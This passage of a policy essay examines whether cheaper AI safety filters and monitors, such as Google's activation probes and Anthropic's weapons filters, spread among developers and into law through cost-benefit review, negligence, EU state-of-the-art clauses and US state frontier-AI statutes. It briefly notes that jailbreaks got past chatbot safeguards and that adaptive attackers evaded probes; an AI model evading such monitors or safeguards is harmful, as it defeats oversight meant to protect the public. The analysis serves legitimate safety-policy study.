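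The author still thinks that a few people inside AI companies could remove a good deal of risk by implementing cheap techniques, and that researchers should avoid designing methods that are very inconvenient to use. But the author is now less enthusiastic about this approach and more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. The author says that thinking from the company's side was good discipline, but that it may have led to too much thought about how to use weak influence and too little about how to cause major changes. The author has promised a fuller account of the shift. For now, it is an experienced researcher's judgement, which carries some weight, but others can't yet check the reasoning behind it.

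### Who runs filters and monitors

Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a developer adopting a cheap method that its rivals had also worked on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that the company uses activation probes in customer-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cost was a stated reason, since checking every exchange with a second language model can double the running cost if that model is about as capable as the first. In tests, a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

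The probe that Kramár and colleagues at Google selected averages its score over short windows of text and then takes the highest average, an idea McKenzie and colleagues had published in 2025. They also tested it against a design from Anthropic's researchers. So developers do draw on competitors' published work on cheap filters, and fairly quickly. It is less clear that the low cost led Google to filter at all. Kramár and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google both had deployed safeguards against misuse in 2025, so cost probably determined which kind of filter Google used for cyberattacks.

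OpenAI's monitoring of agents costs far more than a probe, yet the company extended it after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. It has not published figures showing that the monitoring became cheaper first, and it seems more likely that the attack enlarged the safety budget. OpenAI already had a costly monitor for its own coding agents before July. This was a frontier-class reasoning model that worked at its highest effort and read the agents' full conversation histories. The company described it in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine developers.

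The Chinese developer Z.ai also answered the survey, and reported a safety centre with more than ten technical staff who work on classifiers and on preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Z.ai has no published safety framework, so a company can evidently run classifiers with a small team and without much of the supporting structure that larger developers have built.

| Developer | Filter or monitor | In use | Overall grade from the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
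|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons filters on customers' traffic | 2025 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini | By 2026 | C |
| OpenAI | Activation classifiers and automated investigators for agents | By mid-2026, extended after July | C |
| Z.ai | Safety classifiers of an unspecified kind | By mid-2026 | D- |
| Mistral | Output moderation as an add-on | Late 2024 | F |

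The grades cover safety practice in general, from whistleblowing policies to military contracts. None of the institute's 37 indicators is specifically about filters on customers' traffic, so a developer with a low grade may still have one.

### What price leaves unexplained

Between the institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 rankings, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Price can't explain why they moved in opposite directions, because published safety methods cost both companies about the same, and any drop in price during those months applied to both.

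Belief in the danger is a more plausible cause. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and xAI's own framework allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a test has identified. At Mistral, according to the institute, leaders consistently play down the risks from frontier models. Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have all published no safety framework, although writing one costs little compared with training a model. (Keeping to it can cost a lot, which may be why they haven't.)

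These grades are hard to interpret. Seven reviewers based them on public documents and the survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Those four companies also received the four lowest grades. Some of their low marks may reflect how little they disclosed, though a company that won't answer a safety survey is probably not spending much on safety either.

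Karnofsky's own account of the AI race raises the same difficulty for his hope of exporting cheap measures. He told 80,000 Hours that many of the companies racing to build advanced AI do not believe in the risks, and that some may not care about them. He was defending Anthropic's decision to stay in the race, arguing that the others would be delighted if it left. But a developer that sees no danger would need some other reason to install a safeguard, however cheap, such as easier recruiting or fewer customer complaints.

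Karnofsky thinks a safety measure can help even if some companies don't adopt it. If several responsible companies hold most of the resources, he argues, their AI systems could detect and counter rogue systems built by the rest. That is a reasonable hope for some risks, but partial adoption of weapons filters does not help much, because someone looking for a nerve agent recipe can use whichever capable model has the weakest filter.

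For some developers, the obstacle is how they release their models. NDTV reports that Mistral said the institute's framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can filter the service it hosts, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter, however cheap the filter is.

It also complicates comparisons between developers. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduces a safety ranking in *Toward a safer future* (2026) and explains that its testers reach closed models through the developer's own service but run open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This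 is a sensible way to find out what a determined attacker could get, but it cannot show whether the developer of an open model filters the version it hosts.

Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable. This roughly matches the tradeoff model, in which companies willing to give up little for safety keep the filters and drop the promise that could delay them by months. But the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic later in 2026 suggest that companies can quickly become willing to give up more, for reasons unrelated to the price of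 filters.

### Fitting a method into someone else's product

A method can cost almost nothing to run and still take a lot of work to install. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. When a probe averages its score over a whole document, thousands of harmless words can outweigh a harmful paragraph. Training on long documents would have helped, but it made training more than ten times as expensive. The researchers instead changed how the probe combines its scores, so that the most suspicious part of the text counts for more. Attackers who adapted to the probe still evaded it.

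Another developer can now skip some of that work, since the researchers wrote their paper as a case study for companies that want to do the same. The developer would still need its own training examples and its own probe. Google has started to automate part of the job. AlphaEvolve, its AI system for improving programs, found a probe design that probably beats the other baselines in the team's tests. If this automation works elsewhere, the staff time needed to adapt a probe could fall, as its computing cost already has.

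Shared tools remove other parts of the work. Open-source safeguard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, give a business a ready-made classifier that it can run alongside almost any model, even one whose internals it cannot see. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is a free framework for writing and running evaluations, and Transluce's Docent helps people read the results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it is open-sourcing its evaluations of monitorability. Smaller companies and outside auditors probably gain the most, since a frontier developer with hundreds of engineers could build most of these tools itself.

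Download counts would be weak evidence that these tools raise safety, because an engineer may download a safeguard model, try it briefly and never use it in a product. The number of products that run the model by default would be better evidence, as would the number of companies that will hold back a release because of an Inspect test.

A small example from late 2024 shows why the default matters. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry testing group MLCommons, rates two Mistral models "Fair" through their ordinary programming interface and "Good" with a recipe for output moderation added. This filter was available and required no change to the models, but customers who didn't add it got the less safe version. Turning it on for everyone might have done more good here than halving its price.

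### Methods that pay for themselves

Developers need no outside pressure to adopt some safety methods, because those methods improve the product. An alignment windfall, the opposite of an alignment tax, is a method that makes AI safer and also makes the company money within about a year. Elicit, for instance, sells an AI research assistant that breaks a research task into smaller steps. Its customers stake their reputations on what they write, so they need accurate answers and a process they can follow. Elicit therefore does much the same work to make its system trustworthy as it does to make it sell.

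Proponents think researchers should look for more methods like this. Companies choose among the methods they know about, and start-ups rarely plan more than a few months ahead. A company that finds a windfall has a reason to keep it secret. An outside researcher who finds one and publishes it could change what many companies do without persuading them to care about safety.

Customers pay only for the parts of a safety method that benefit them. For example, an agent that thinks through the consequences of a plan before acting is more useful because it catches plans that would fail or cost too much. The same procedure could check whether the plan would harm anyone else, but that check takes a little longer and sometimes stops the agent from doing what the customer asked. A developer can keep the profitable checks and leave out the one that protects other people. Training on human feedback has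 the same weakness, since the developer decides whether raters should reward harmlessness or only helpfulness.

Almost no customer gets a better answer because a weapons filter blocks questions about nerve agents, and a few get no answer to a legitimate question. The people these filters protect are mostly not customers, so the market does little to spread them. A legal requirement would matter most for this kind of method.

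Public rankings could give developers a commercial reason to use such filters. Artificial Analysis published its safety index on 1 December 2026 to help buyers choose between models, and worked with Nvidia and Microsoft to develop a list of risks for business users. A model scores higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, so a developer cannot reach the top by refusing everything. If buyers take the index seriously, a filter with few false refusals helps a developer sell its model, and buyers would be another group of outsiders the developer wants to satisfy. The index initially covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and a company that installs a filter to climb the ranking has little reason to make it cover anything else.

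## How could a cheaper method change what the law requires?

Market forces do little to spread weapons filters, so their use may depend on a legal duty. A lower price can create or strengthen such a duty in at least five ways, some of which need no new legislation.

| Route | What a lower price changes | Who then acts | New statute needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit review | The benefits of a rule now exceed its costs | A regulator | No, if the regulator already has power over the subject |
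| Negligence | Leaving the precaution out becomes unreasonable | A court, after someone has suffered harm | No |
| State-of-the-art clauses | Developers can no longer call the method impractical | The regulator that enforces the clause | No, where the clause is already law, as in the EU |
| Codification | Leading companies adopt the method, and lawmakers copy them | A legislature, or the body it has asked to write detailed rules | Usually |
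| Automatability triggers | A dormant duty takes effect | An official who confirms that the price has fallen | Yes, in advance |

### Cost-benefit review

A regulator that uses cost-benefit review adopts a rule only if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. In the United States, President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 told federal agencies to regulate only where they could reasonably determine that the benefits justified the costs. When a safety method gets cheaper, a rule requiring it that once failed this test can pass, even if the danger hasn't changed.

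Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year running its models, and a weapons filter would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so $500 million could represent a 1% yearly chance of an attack that does $50 billion of damage. Anthropic's 2025 filter had a 23.7% overhead, which would cost the developer $2.37 billion a year, almost five times the harm prevented, so a rule requiring the filter would fail a cost-benefit test. The 2026 version has a 1% overhead, which would cost $100 million a year, so the rule would pass.

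The filter breaks even at an overhead of 5%. Anthropic's two-stage cascade, which came between those two versions, would have an overhead of about 6.6% and cost about $660 million, so a rule requiring it would still fail. The outcome changes only when a probe replaces the cascade's first check. Halving the overhead again, to 0.5%, would save the developer another $50 million a year but would not change the regulator's decision. For this route, a saving matters most when it brings a method's overhead below the break-even point.

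Regulators have to estimate costs in advance and can easily overestimate them if they ignore technical progress. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's rule on emissions from power stations. Its estimated cost fell well below the original figure, largely because renewable energy kept getting cheaper. Developers make this mistake less likely when they publish what their safety methods cost, as Anthropic did.

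Even if a rule would pass the review, an agency can propose it only if a legislature has given the agency legal authority over AI companies. Legislatures can also ignore the test, enacting laws that fail it or rejecting laws that meet it. O'Keefe and Frazier expect cheaper compliance to improve the balance of costs and benefits for many AI policies, but they only hope that this will affect whether and when lawmakers adopt those policies.

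### Negligence and the Learned Hand formula

Negligence law lets an injured person claim damages from someone who failed to take reasonable care. Courts develop this law case by case, so a precaution can become mandatory without a legislature voting on it. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947).

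In January 1944, two men from a tug badly adjusted the mooring lines of the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour at a New York pier. It broke loose with five other barges, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*'s hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but it sank because nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, who was supposed to look after it, had left the evening before. The court had to decide whether his absence meant that the barge's owner had failed to take proper care.

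Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

In the filter example, P is 1% and L is $50 billion, so P × L is $500 million. When B is $2.37 billion, the developer can leave the filter out without being negligent. When B is $100 million, it can't. (If the filter stopped only half of the attacks, the right comparison would be with half of P × L. That is $250 million, still more than the filter costs.)

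Hand put no numbers into his formula, and the court held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The court left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, and suggested that custom might settle the question.

An AI developer can also defend leaving out a filter as normal practice if few of its competitors use one. Hand had already limited that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges along the east coast passed a safe anchorage and met a gale, and each lost a barge. With working radios, their masters would have heard a forecast of worse weather, but only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios. The court still held the tugs liable because an adequate set was available "at small cost", was reasonably reliable and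 gave a great deal of protection. Hand reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a new device, and that when some firms have thought it necessary, a court can find that they were right and the others "too slack".

A court could reason the same way about weapons filters, since Anthropic already runs them on customers' traffic. Every developer that installs a cheap filter makes it harder for the others to defend not having one. Judges still cite the radio case, as a federal court in Wisconsin did in 2023 in a suit against the machinery maker Caterpillar. But both of Hand's opinions are about shipping, and neither binds the state courts that hear most negligence claims.

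### What the $10 billion example hides

The example assumes a 1% chance of an attack, but nobody has the statistics to establish that figure. If an attack would do $50 billion of damage, the 23.7% filter is worth its cost only if the yearly chance of an attack is above about 4.7%, while the 1% filter is worth its cost above 0.2%. The lower price changes the answer only for people whose estimates lie between those two figures. Someone who puts the chance at 10% already wanted the expensive filter, and someone who puts it at 0.01% doesn't want even the cheap one. A lower price reduces how much danger an advocate of regulation has to prove, but it can't settle a disagreement as large as the one between these two people.

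The same $500 million of expected harm could come from a 0.01% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, such as a pandemic. No developer could pay for that, and no insurer would cover it in full. If the developer's assets and insurance come to $100 billion, its expected loss in court is at most 0.01% of that, or $10 million a year. The filter costs ten times as much. A developer that cared only about money would leave it out and accept the small risk of bankruptcy, even if a court would later find it negligent. The overhead would have to fall to 0.1% before the threat of a lawsuit made the filter worth buying.

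A regulator, by contrast, can count the whole $5 trillion and require the filter in advance, so cost-benefit review handles very large harms better than negligence law does. Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability. O'Keefe and Frazier cite Gabriel Weil, who treats liability as the indispensable core of AI governance, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue from the history of cybersecurity that it will be inadequate.

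The example also doesn't show who bears the loss. Cost-benefit review adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a rule that mostly protects strangers can pass even if it leaves the developer $100 million a year worse off, which gives the developer a good reason to lobby against it. The example also leaves out what false refusals, staff time and paperwork would cost the developer.

In a negligence suit, the victims must show that the missing precaution caused their loss. In *Carroll Towing*, this requirement limited the barge owner's loss to a third of its compensation for the sinking. The court held the bargee's absence responsible for the sinking, but not for the barges breaking loose, because the men adjusting the lines would have ignored him if he had protested. A developer without a filter could similarly argue that the attacker would have obtained the same instructions from a rival's model,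 or from an open-weight model running without a filter. The argument gets weaker as more developers install filters.

### Clauses that refer to the state of the art

Some laws set a standard that rises as technology improves. Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, providers of systems that generate content must mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form. The marking must be "robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted in Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The text adopted in 2024 also requires providers to consider the costs of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider can therefore argue that a better marking method is too expensive, but that argument fails if the method becomes cheap.

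The Act's copyright rules use similar wording. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, developers of general-purpose models need a policy for detecting, including through "state-of-the-art technologies", when rights holders have reserved their rights.

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks (roughly, society-wide dangers), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes in more detail how to meet these requirements. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the Act.

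Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often require them to "adopt at least the state of the art". They can use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk. They also promise to keep their safety framework, the document describing how they manage these risks, at least state of the art. Once a model is on the market, they must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate.

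Under the code's principle on innovation, if a developer shows that a more efficient method makes a model at least as safe, signatories recognise the method as an advance in the state of the art, "meriting consideration for wider adoption". The principle also covers methods that reduce biological risks without hindering useful biomedical work, so a filter with fewer false refusals could qualify even if it used no less computation.

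Anthropic's cascade with a probe seems to fit this description, since it used far less computation than the 2025 design with no visible loss of protection. The cascade could matter to other developers without the EU amending anything. The Commission's AI Office could ask another signatory why its framework relied on something weaker. Since the cascade's overhead is 1%, the signatory would find it hard to answer that the better method cost too much.

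The wording still allows a developer to resist adopting a method. A method can merit consideration without being compulsory, and an expensive method can also be the state of the art. Signatories also accept that their efforts should be proportionate to the risk, so a developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to need the filter. But the code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully, which should make it harder for a developer to delay a safeguard merely because nobody can agree on the probability of an attack.

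### Codification

A cheap method can become a legal requirement through codification, in which lawmakers write into law what some companies already do voluntarily. If leading companies have adopted the method, they have little reason to object, because they already pay for it and gain if the law makes their rivals pay for it too. Lawmakers gain a text that companies have already tried out.

The safety frameworks in the EU code largely came about this way. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes them as the companies' own safety policies under another name. Anthropic's policy had reached version 2.2 by May 2025, two months before the code appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the code's measures alongside the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. One measure commits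 signatories to base decisions about developing, releasing or using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable.

Companies then write new policies to fit the law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft that a developer could adapt, draws mainly on the EU code. It also uses elements common to existing company policies and California's transparency law for frontier developers, SB 53. A company that starts from this draft would take on practices that other companies began voluntarily and lawmakers later adopted.

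However, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the minimum standard in the EU code's safety chapter to be "far beyond current industry practices". If so, the drafters took a starting point and a vocabulary from voluntary practice, but it did not limit how much they could ask for.

The rules mostly adopted a procedure from the companies. Under the code, a developer must describe which safeguards it would need at each level of risk, but it has considerable freedom to choose them. Such a document always took little effort to write, so its adoption into law is weak evidence that a filter would be adopted too once its overhead fell. A law that named a particular filter would be better evidence, though it might also keep a weak method in use.

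Lawmakers can only copy a practice into law if it still exists when they legislate. A cheap filter is more likely to last that long than a costly promise to pause training, because a company saves little by switching the filter off.

### Automatability triggers

O'Keefe and Frazier propose that a legislature could pass a law now but delay its duties until AI can do the compliance work below a price the legislature sets. They call this an automatability trigger. An official decides when the market has reached that price.

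One example is a law that would fine anyone who exported the weights of certain dangerous models without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and gave someone without advanced training substantial help in engineering a pathogen. "Substantial" means raising the person's chance of success by 50% or cutting the cost by 50%, compared with having only the internet. Human experts currently do much of the testing for this kind of help, and a large company can afford that testing more easily than a small one.

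The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test met four conditions:

- It can tell whether the law covers a given model.
- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones.
- Every company subject to the law can buy it on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily review.

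O'Keefe and Frazier offer the figures only as illustrations. The limit on missed models would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the Secretary would need to see it catch about 300 in a row, and there may not be 300 such models to test. Even an accurate test could raise many false alarms. If 5 models in 1,000 were dangerous, a test at the permitted error rates would flag about 15, and about 10 of those would be harmless. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that someone could misuse the test as a training signal to make a model better at designing pathogens.

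A trigger could also take effect too late, because it depends on the price of compliance, not the level of danger. Suppose the filter in the $10 billion example prevented $3 billion of expected harm instead of $500 million. The filter would have been worth its cost at an overhead of 23.7%, so a trigger set at 1% would have delayed a worthwhile duty by about a year.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised this and other objections with both authors on the podcast *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026). He pointed out that regulators have sometimes ordered carmakers to cut emissions before the necessary technology existed, leaving them to develop it by the deadline. Frazier replied that he expects AI will be able to handle compliance fairly soon, and suggested that the law take effect after a set period, such as 18 months or three years, even without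 a cheap tool. This seems a clear improvement, since it limits the delay and still rewards anyone who builds the tool early. O'Keefe, who worries more about regulating too late, argued that the usual alternative is for a legislature to do nothing. A trigger at least commits it to act if the price falls.

Rozenshtein also asked why AI companies would build a tool that brings a regulation into force against them. O'Keefe thought that antitrust law would probably stop the companies from agreeing not to build it, and that another firm could build it on top of an existing model. An outside firm could plausibly build software that tests models or writes reports, but this is less plausible for activation probes, which it can't train without the developer's cooperation. A legislature could still write a trigger for filters, such as a duty that begins once an independent laboratory measures an overhead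 below 2%. But a developer that opposed the duty might then have a reason to keep its lowest-overhead design secret.

Some burdens would remain after a trigger took effect. If a law requires people to attack a model by hand, or makes a developer wait six months before releasing its weights, AI can't remove that labour or shorten the wait. O'Keefe and Frazier stress that regulation also causes losses beyond the cost of compliance, such as products that never reach the market. Rozenshtein suggested that large AI companies might care little about the paperwork and object mainly to what a rule would stop them from doing. O'Keefe accepted that cheap compliance would not resolve that disagreement, but he thought it would let people argue about it directly.

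## Has lower cost led to regulation?

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to regulate frontier developers on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed another, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. If safety had become much cheaper in between and Newsom had changed his mind because of that, the change would be good evidence that lower cost makes a legal duty easier to enact. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, so there are now four bills to compare.

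### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses in late August. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures against critical harm before training such a model. It would then have had to test the model before release, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. If a model did serious harm, a first fine could have reached 10% of the computing cost of training it, and later fines 30%. For the cheapest model covered, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

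Much of what SB 1047 required resembled what companies had already promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, pledged to publish safety frameworks and not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. The same three companies opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). One difference was that the bill would have let a court or California's attorney general judge whether a risk was acceptable, rather than leaving that to each company as the pledge did.

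Opponents predicted large economic losses without estimating the cost of compliance. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which appeared on a California Chamber of Commerce website, concluded that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would shut down or leave. Its dollar figures describe the size of the industry, and some cover far more than AI. For example, the $24 billion for annual wages covers most commercial research in engineering and the physical and life sciences.

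Encina's argument is mainly about liability. In 2023, researchers published an attack that got past the safeguards of several leading chatbots, so a developer might be unable to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk. Making the safeguards harder to break might have answered this objection, but making them cheaper would not have.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that the bill could give the public false confidence because it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. He mentioned harm to innovation only briefly and did not mention the cost of compliance. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

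A governor's veto message may not give his real reasons, and SB 53, which he signed in 2025, casts some doubt on the reasons he stated. It also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. If the size threshold had been his main objection, he would probably have vetoed SB 53 too.

### The laws that passed

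SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The developer must follow its framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise the alarm. But it sets no standard for the framework to meet. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it.

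The leading companies already did most of this. A developer can meet the reporting duty with its system card, a document many already publish with a new model. Anthropic supported the bill. Business groups still objected, and in response lawmakers removed the yearly outside audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, exempting smaller companies from the heavier duties.

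California estimated what the bill would cost the state, but not what it would cost developers. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) examined the version that still contained audits and expected the Department of Justice to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. A California ballot proposal for a commission to oversee frontier companies would have needed far more staff and money. The *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) put the cost at tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees and penalties on the companies would mostly cover.

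The only estimate of a developer's workload is for complying with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, gave the bill to several leading language models and asked how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The first-year range equals about half to one and a half full-time jobs. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate would cost $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million.

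Rinehart opposes the bill and thinks its supporters play down the costs, so his low estimates carry more weight than they would from a supporter. They are still weak evidence, because the models' estimates varied widely and staff hours don't include losses from a delayed release. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* had earlier used the same method, asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers facing a Californian privacy rule and a federal reporting rule. Their estimates were much higher than the official ones, but that doesn't show which were right.

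Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, defended it by saying it "will not require many changes" at the vast majority of AI companies. The committee version that Rinehart described was more demanding than this suggests. It required regular outside audits and banned the release of unreasonably risky models. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

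The final text of New York's RAISE Act followed in March 2026. The original covered developers based on how much they spent on computing. The final version instead covers those with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53 does, and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Fines cannot exceed $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York is stricter than California in two respects: developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That office could tighten the duties without another vote in the legislature.

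Illinois then restored the audits that California had dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as largely modelled on the other two laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require an independent audit every year. The requirement begins in January 2028. Auditors check whether a developer has followed its own published policies, so a company with undemanding policies should pass fairly easily. The law firm Akerman calls the bill "intentionally modest" and notes that it addresses risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, that few people would say should go unregulated.

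There seems to be no public estimate of what these audits will cost. Even a $5 million audit would equal only 1% of revenue for the smallest company required to have one, and a negligible share for the largest.

| Bill | Outcome | Main duties | Published estimate of developers' costs | Fit with existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed, September 2024 | Safeguards, testing, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | None; opponents predicted that companies would leave | Close to voluntary pledges, but with outside judgement and large fines |
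| SB 53 (California) | Signed, September 2025 | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports | None; about $2 million a year for the state's justice department | Very close at leading companies |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed, December 2025; final text March 2026 | As in California, with faster incident reports and a rule-making office | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, for an earlier and stricter version | Close, by its sponsor's account |
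| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed, July 2026 | As in California, plus yearly audits from 2028 | None | Close, except for the audits |

### Cheaper compliance or lighter duties?

The largest known fall in the cost of a safety method came too late to have caused SB 53 or the original RAISE Act. Anthropic published its filter with a 1% overhead in January 2026, after both governors had signed. SB 53 also does not require the filter. A developer could apparently comply with the law without running one, as long as it published a framework that honestly said so.

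Lawmakers kept costs low by imposing light duties and exempting the companies that could least afford them. O'Keefe and Frazier find the same approach in AI regulation generally. The most careful proposals apply only to firms that do the riskiest work and can best bear the expense, which is why so many use thresholds based on computing or revenue. Limiting a law in this way reduces its total cost without any progress in safety research.

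Company practice probably also helped, since the leading developers had already written safety frameworks by 2025. Proponents of cheaper methods can fairly cite this move from company practice to law as partial support, but frameworks were cheap from the start. Good evidence would be a legal requirement that failed to pass when it was expensive to meet, then passed in the same form after the cost fell.

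Audit requirements are the nearest example of lower cost leading to regulation. California removed them in September 2025, and Illinois lawmakers approved them by the end of May 2026. But nobody has shown that audits became cheaper in those eight months, and other explanations seem at least as good. Illinois could build on two existing laws. Its bill had broadly bipartisan sponsors, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and gave developers until 2028 to prepare. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a general shift from trusting developers' own reports to having outsiders verify them. Once a law requires companies to publish their promises, checking whether they keep them is an obvious next step.

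High costs have not stopped legislatures elsewhere. California passed its consumer privacy act in 2018, a year before the state published its $55 billion estimate. O'Keefe and Frazier also cite an estimate that companies in the United States and Canada spend $61 billion a year complying with rules against financial crime. The bank HSBC once estimated its own costs at $750 million to $800 million a year, equal to a quarter of the operating budget of its American business. By one estimate, the average firm across all industries spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. In an AI company with 1,000 employees on similar pay, that would be about 13 people, many times the workload that Rinehart estimated for the RAISE Act using chatbots.

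The frontier AI laws therefore cost little to comply with by the standards of regulation, but companies and trade groups still fought hard over them. They fought hardest against outside judgement, liability and the power to stop a release. A better filter does not directly make any of these less burdensome.

### Developers ask for national rules

By autumn 2026, some companies that had opposed SB 1047 were calling for regulation. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

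Safety had just become more expensive for OpenAI, which had widened its monitoring and paused training that summer. A company in that position gains if its rivals must also pay for safety, so a high alignment tax can also increase demand for regulation if some companies are paying it voluntarily. The third premise implies the opposite, but this effect probably occurs only after an alarming incident has made those companies willing to pay.

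A national law could also free developers from following several state laws. AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, a brief account on a site for software buyers, describes a draft bill from June 2026 by a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives. By that account, large frontier developers would face two outside audits a year, and states could pass no new laws on AI development for three years. A company might support such a bill for the limit on state laws and accept the audits. However, state laws may already have some of the effect of a national one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will operate the same models everywhere.

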